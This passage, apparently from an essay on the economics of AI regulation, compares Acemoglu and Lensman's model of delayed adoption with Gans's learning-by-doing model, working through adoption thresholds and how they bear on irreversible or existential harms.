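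They also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly. If the new technology grows at 4 percent instead of 3, the waits in this example rise from 10 to 11 years and from 17 to 19. A disaster does more damage as the technology becomes more capable, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

All this assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, but think it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, he gives the costs of misinformation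 and the disruption of education as examples of harms he thinks are hard to assess without real use.

Gans's model has two periods. Adopting the technology brings a benefit *b* per unit and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage *d*. If it is harmful, people discover this in the first period with a probability equal to the share of the economy that has adopted it. They therefore learn nothing if no one adopts it, and learn for certain whether it is harmful if the whole economy does.

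If people can reverse their decision, they should either adopt the technology completely or not at all. Adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below

(1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*)

where *δ* is now the weight on the second period. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff Gans starts from gives a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9, the limit is 39 percent. Without any learning it would be 25 percent, so the chance to learn justifies taking a risk that would otherwise be too high.

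Adoption should be more cautious if it can't be reversed. With the same figures and a 20 percent probability of harm, the best choice is to adopt the technology in about 69 percent of the economy and expand only if no harm appears. Reversible adoption should cover the whole economy from the start. Some adoption can be worthwhile even when the probability of harm is 28 percent, although a planner who expected to learn nothing would then adopt none.

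Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversible damage is a reason to hold back, but they disagree about what people learn while they wait. Delay gives people time to learn about the harms if laboratory work can reveal them, but if only use reveals them, delay mostly postpones both the benefits and the discovery. A government that orders a delay should therefore make sure someone is doing the research that justifies it, as Gans also recommends. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* proposes small experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause.

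In both models, people survive the harm, and its size is proportional to how much they have adopted the technology, so neither model describes a final failure. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge in a footnote that their way of weighing damage against output may not hold for existential risk. Gans's case for early adoption depends on people being able to act on bad news in the second period. If the first harm killed everyone, learning by doing would have no value, and faults that can be found only through use would be part of the floor.

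Partial adoption can still help if the dangerous fault appears on a small scale first, as engine failures did when airlines flew twin-engined aircraft near airports. But a one-chance transition that behaved like the Millennium Bridge would look safe during a careful, gradual expansion until it reached the scale at which it failed.
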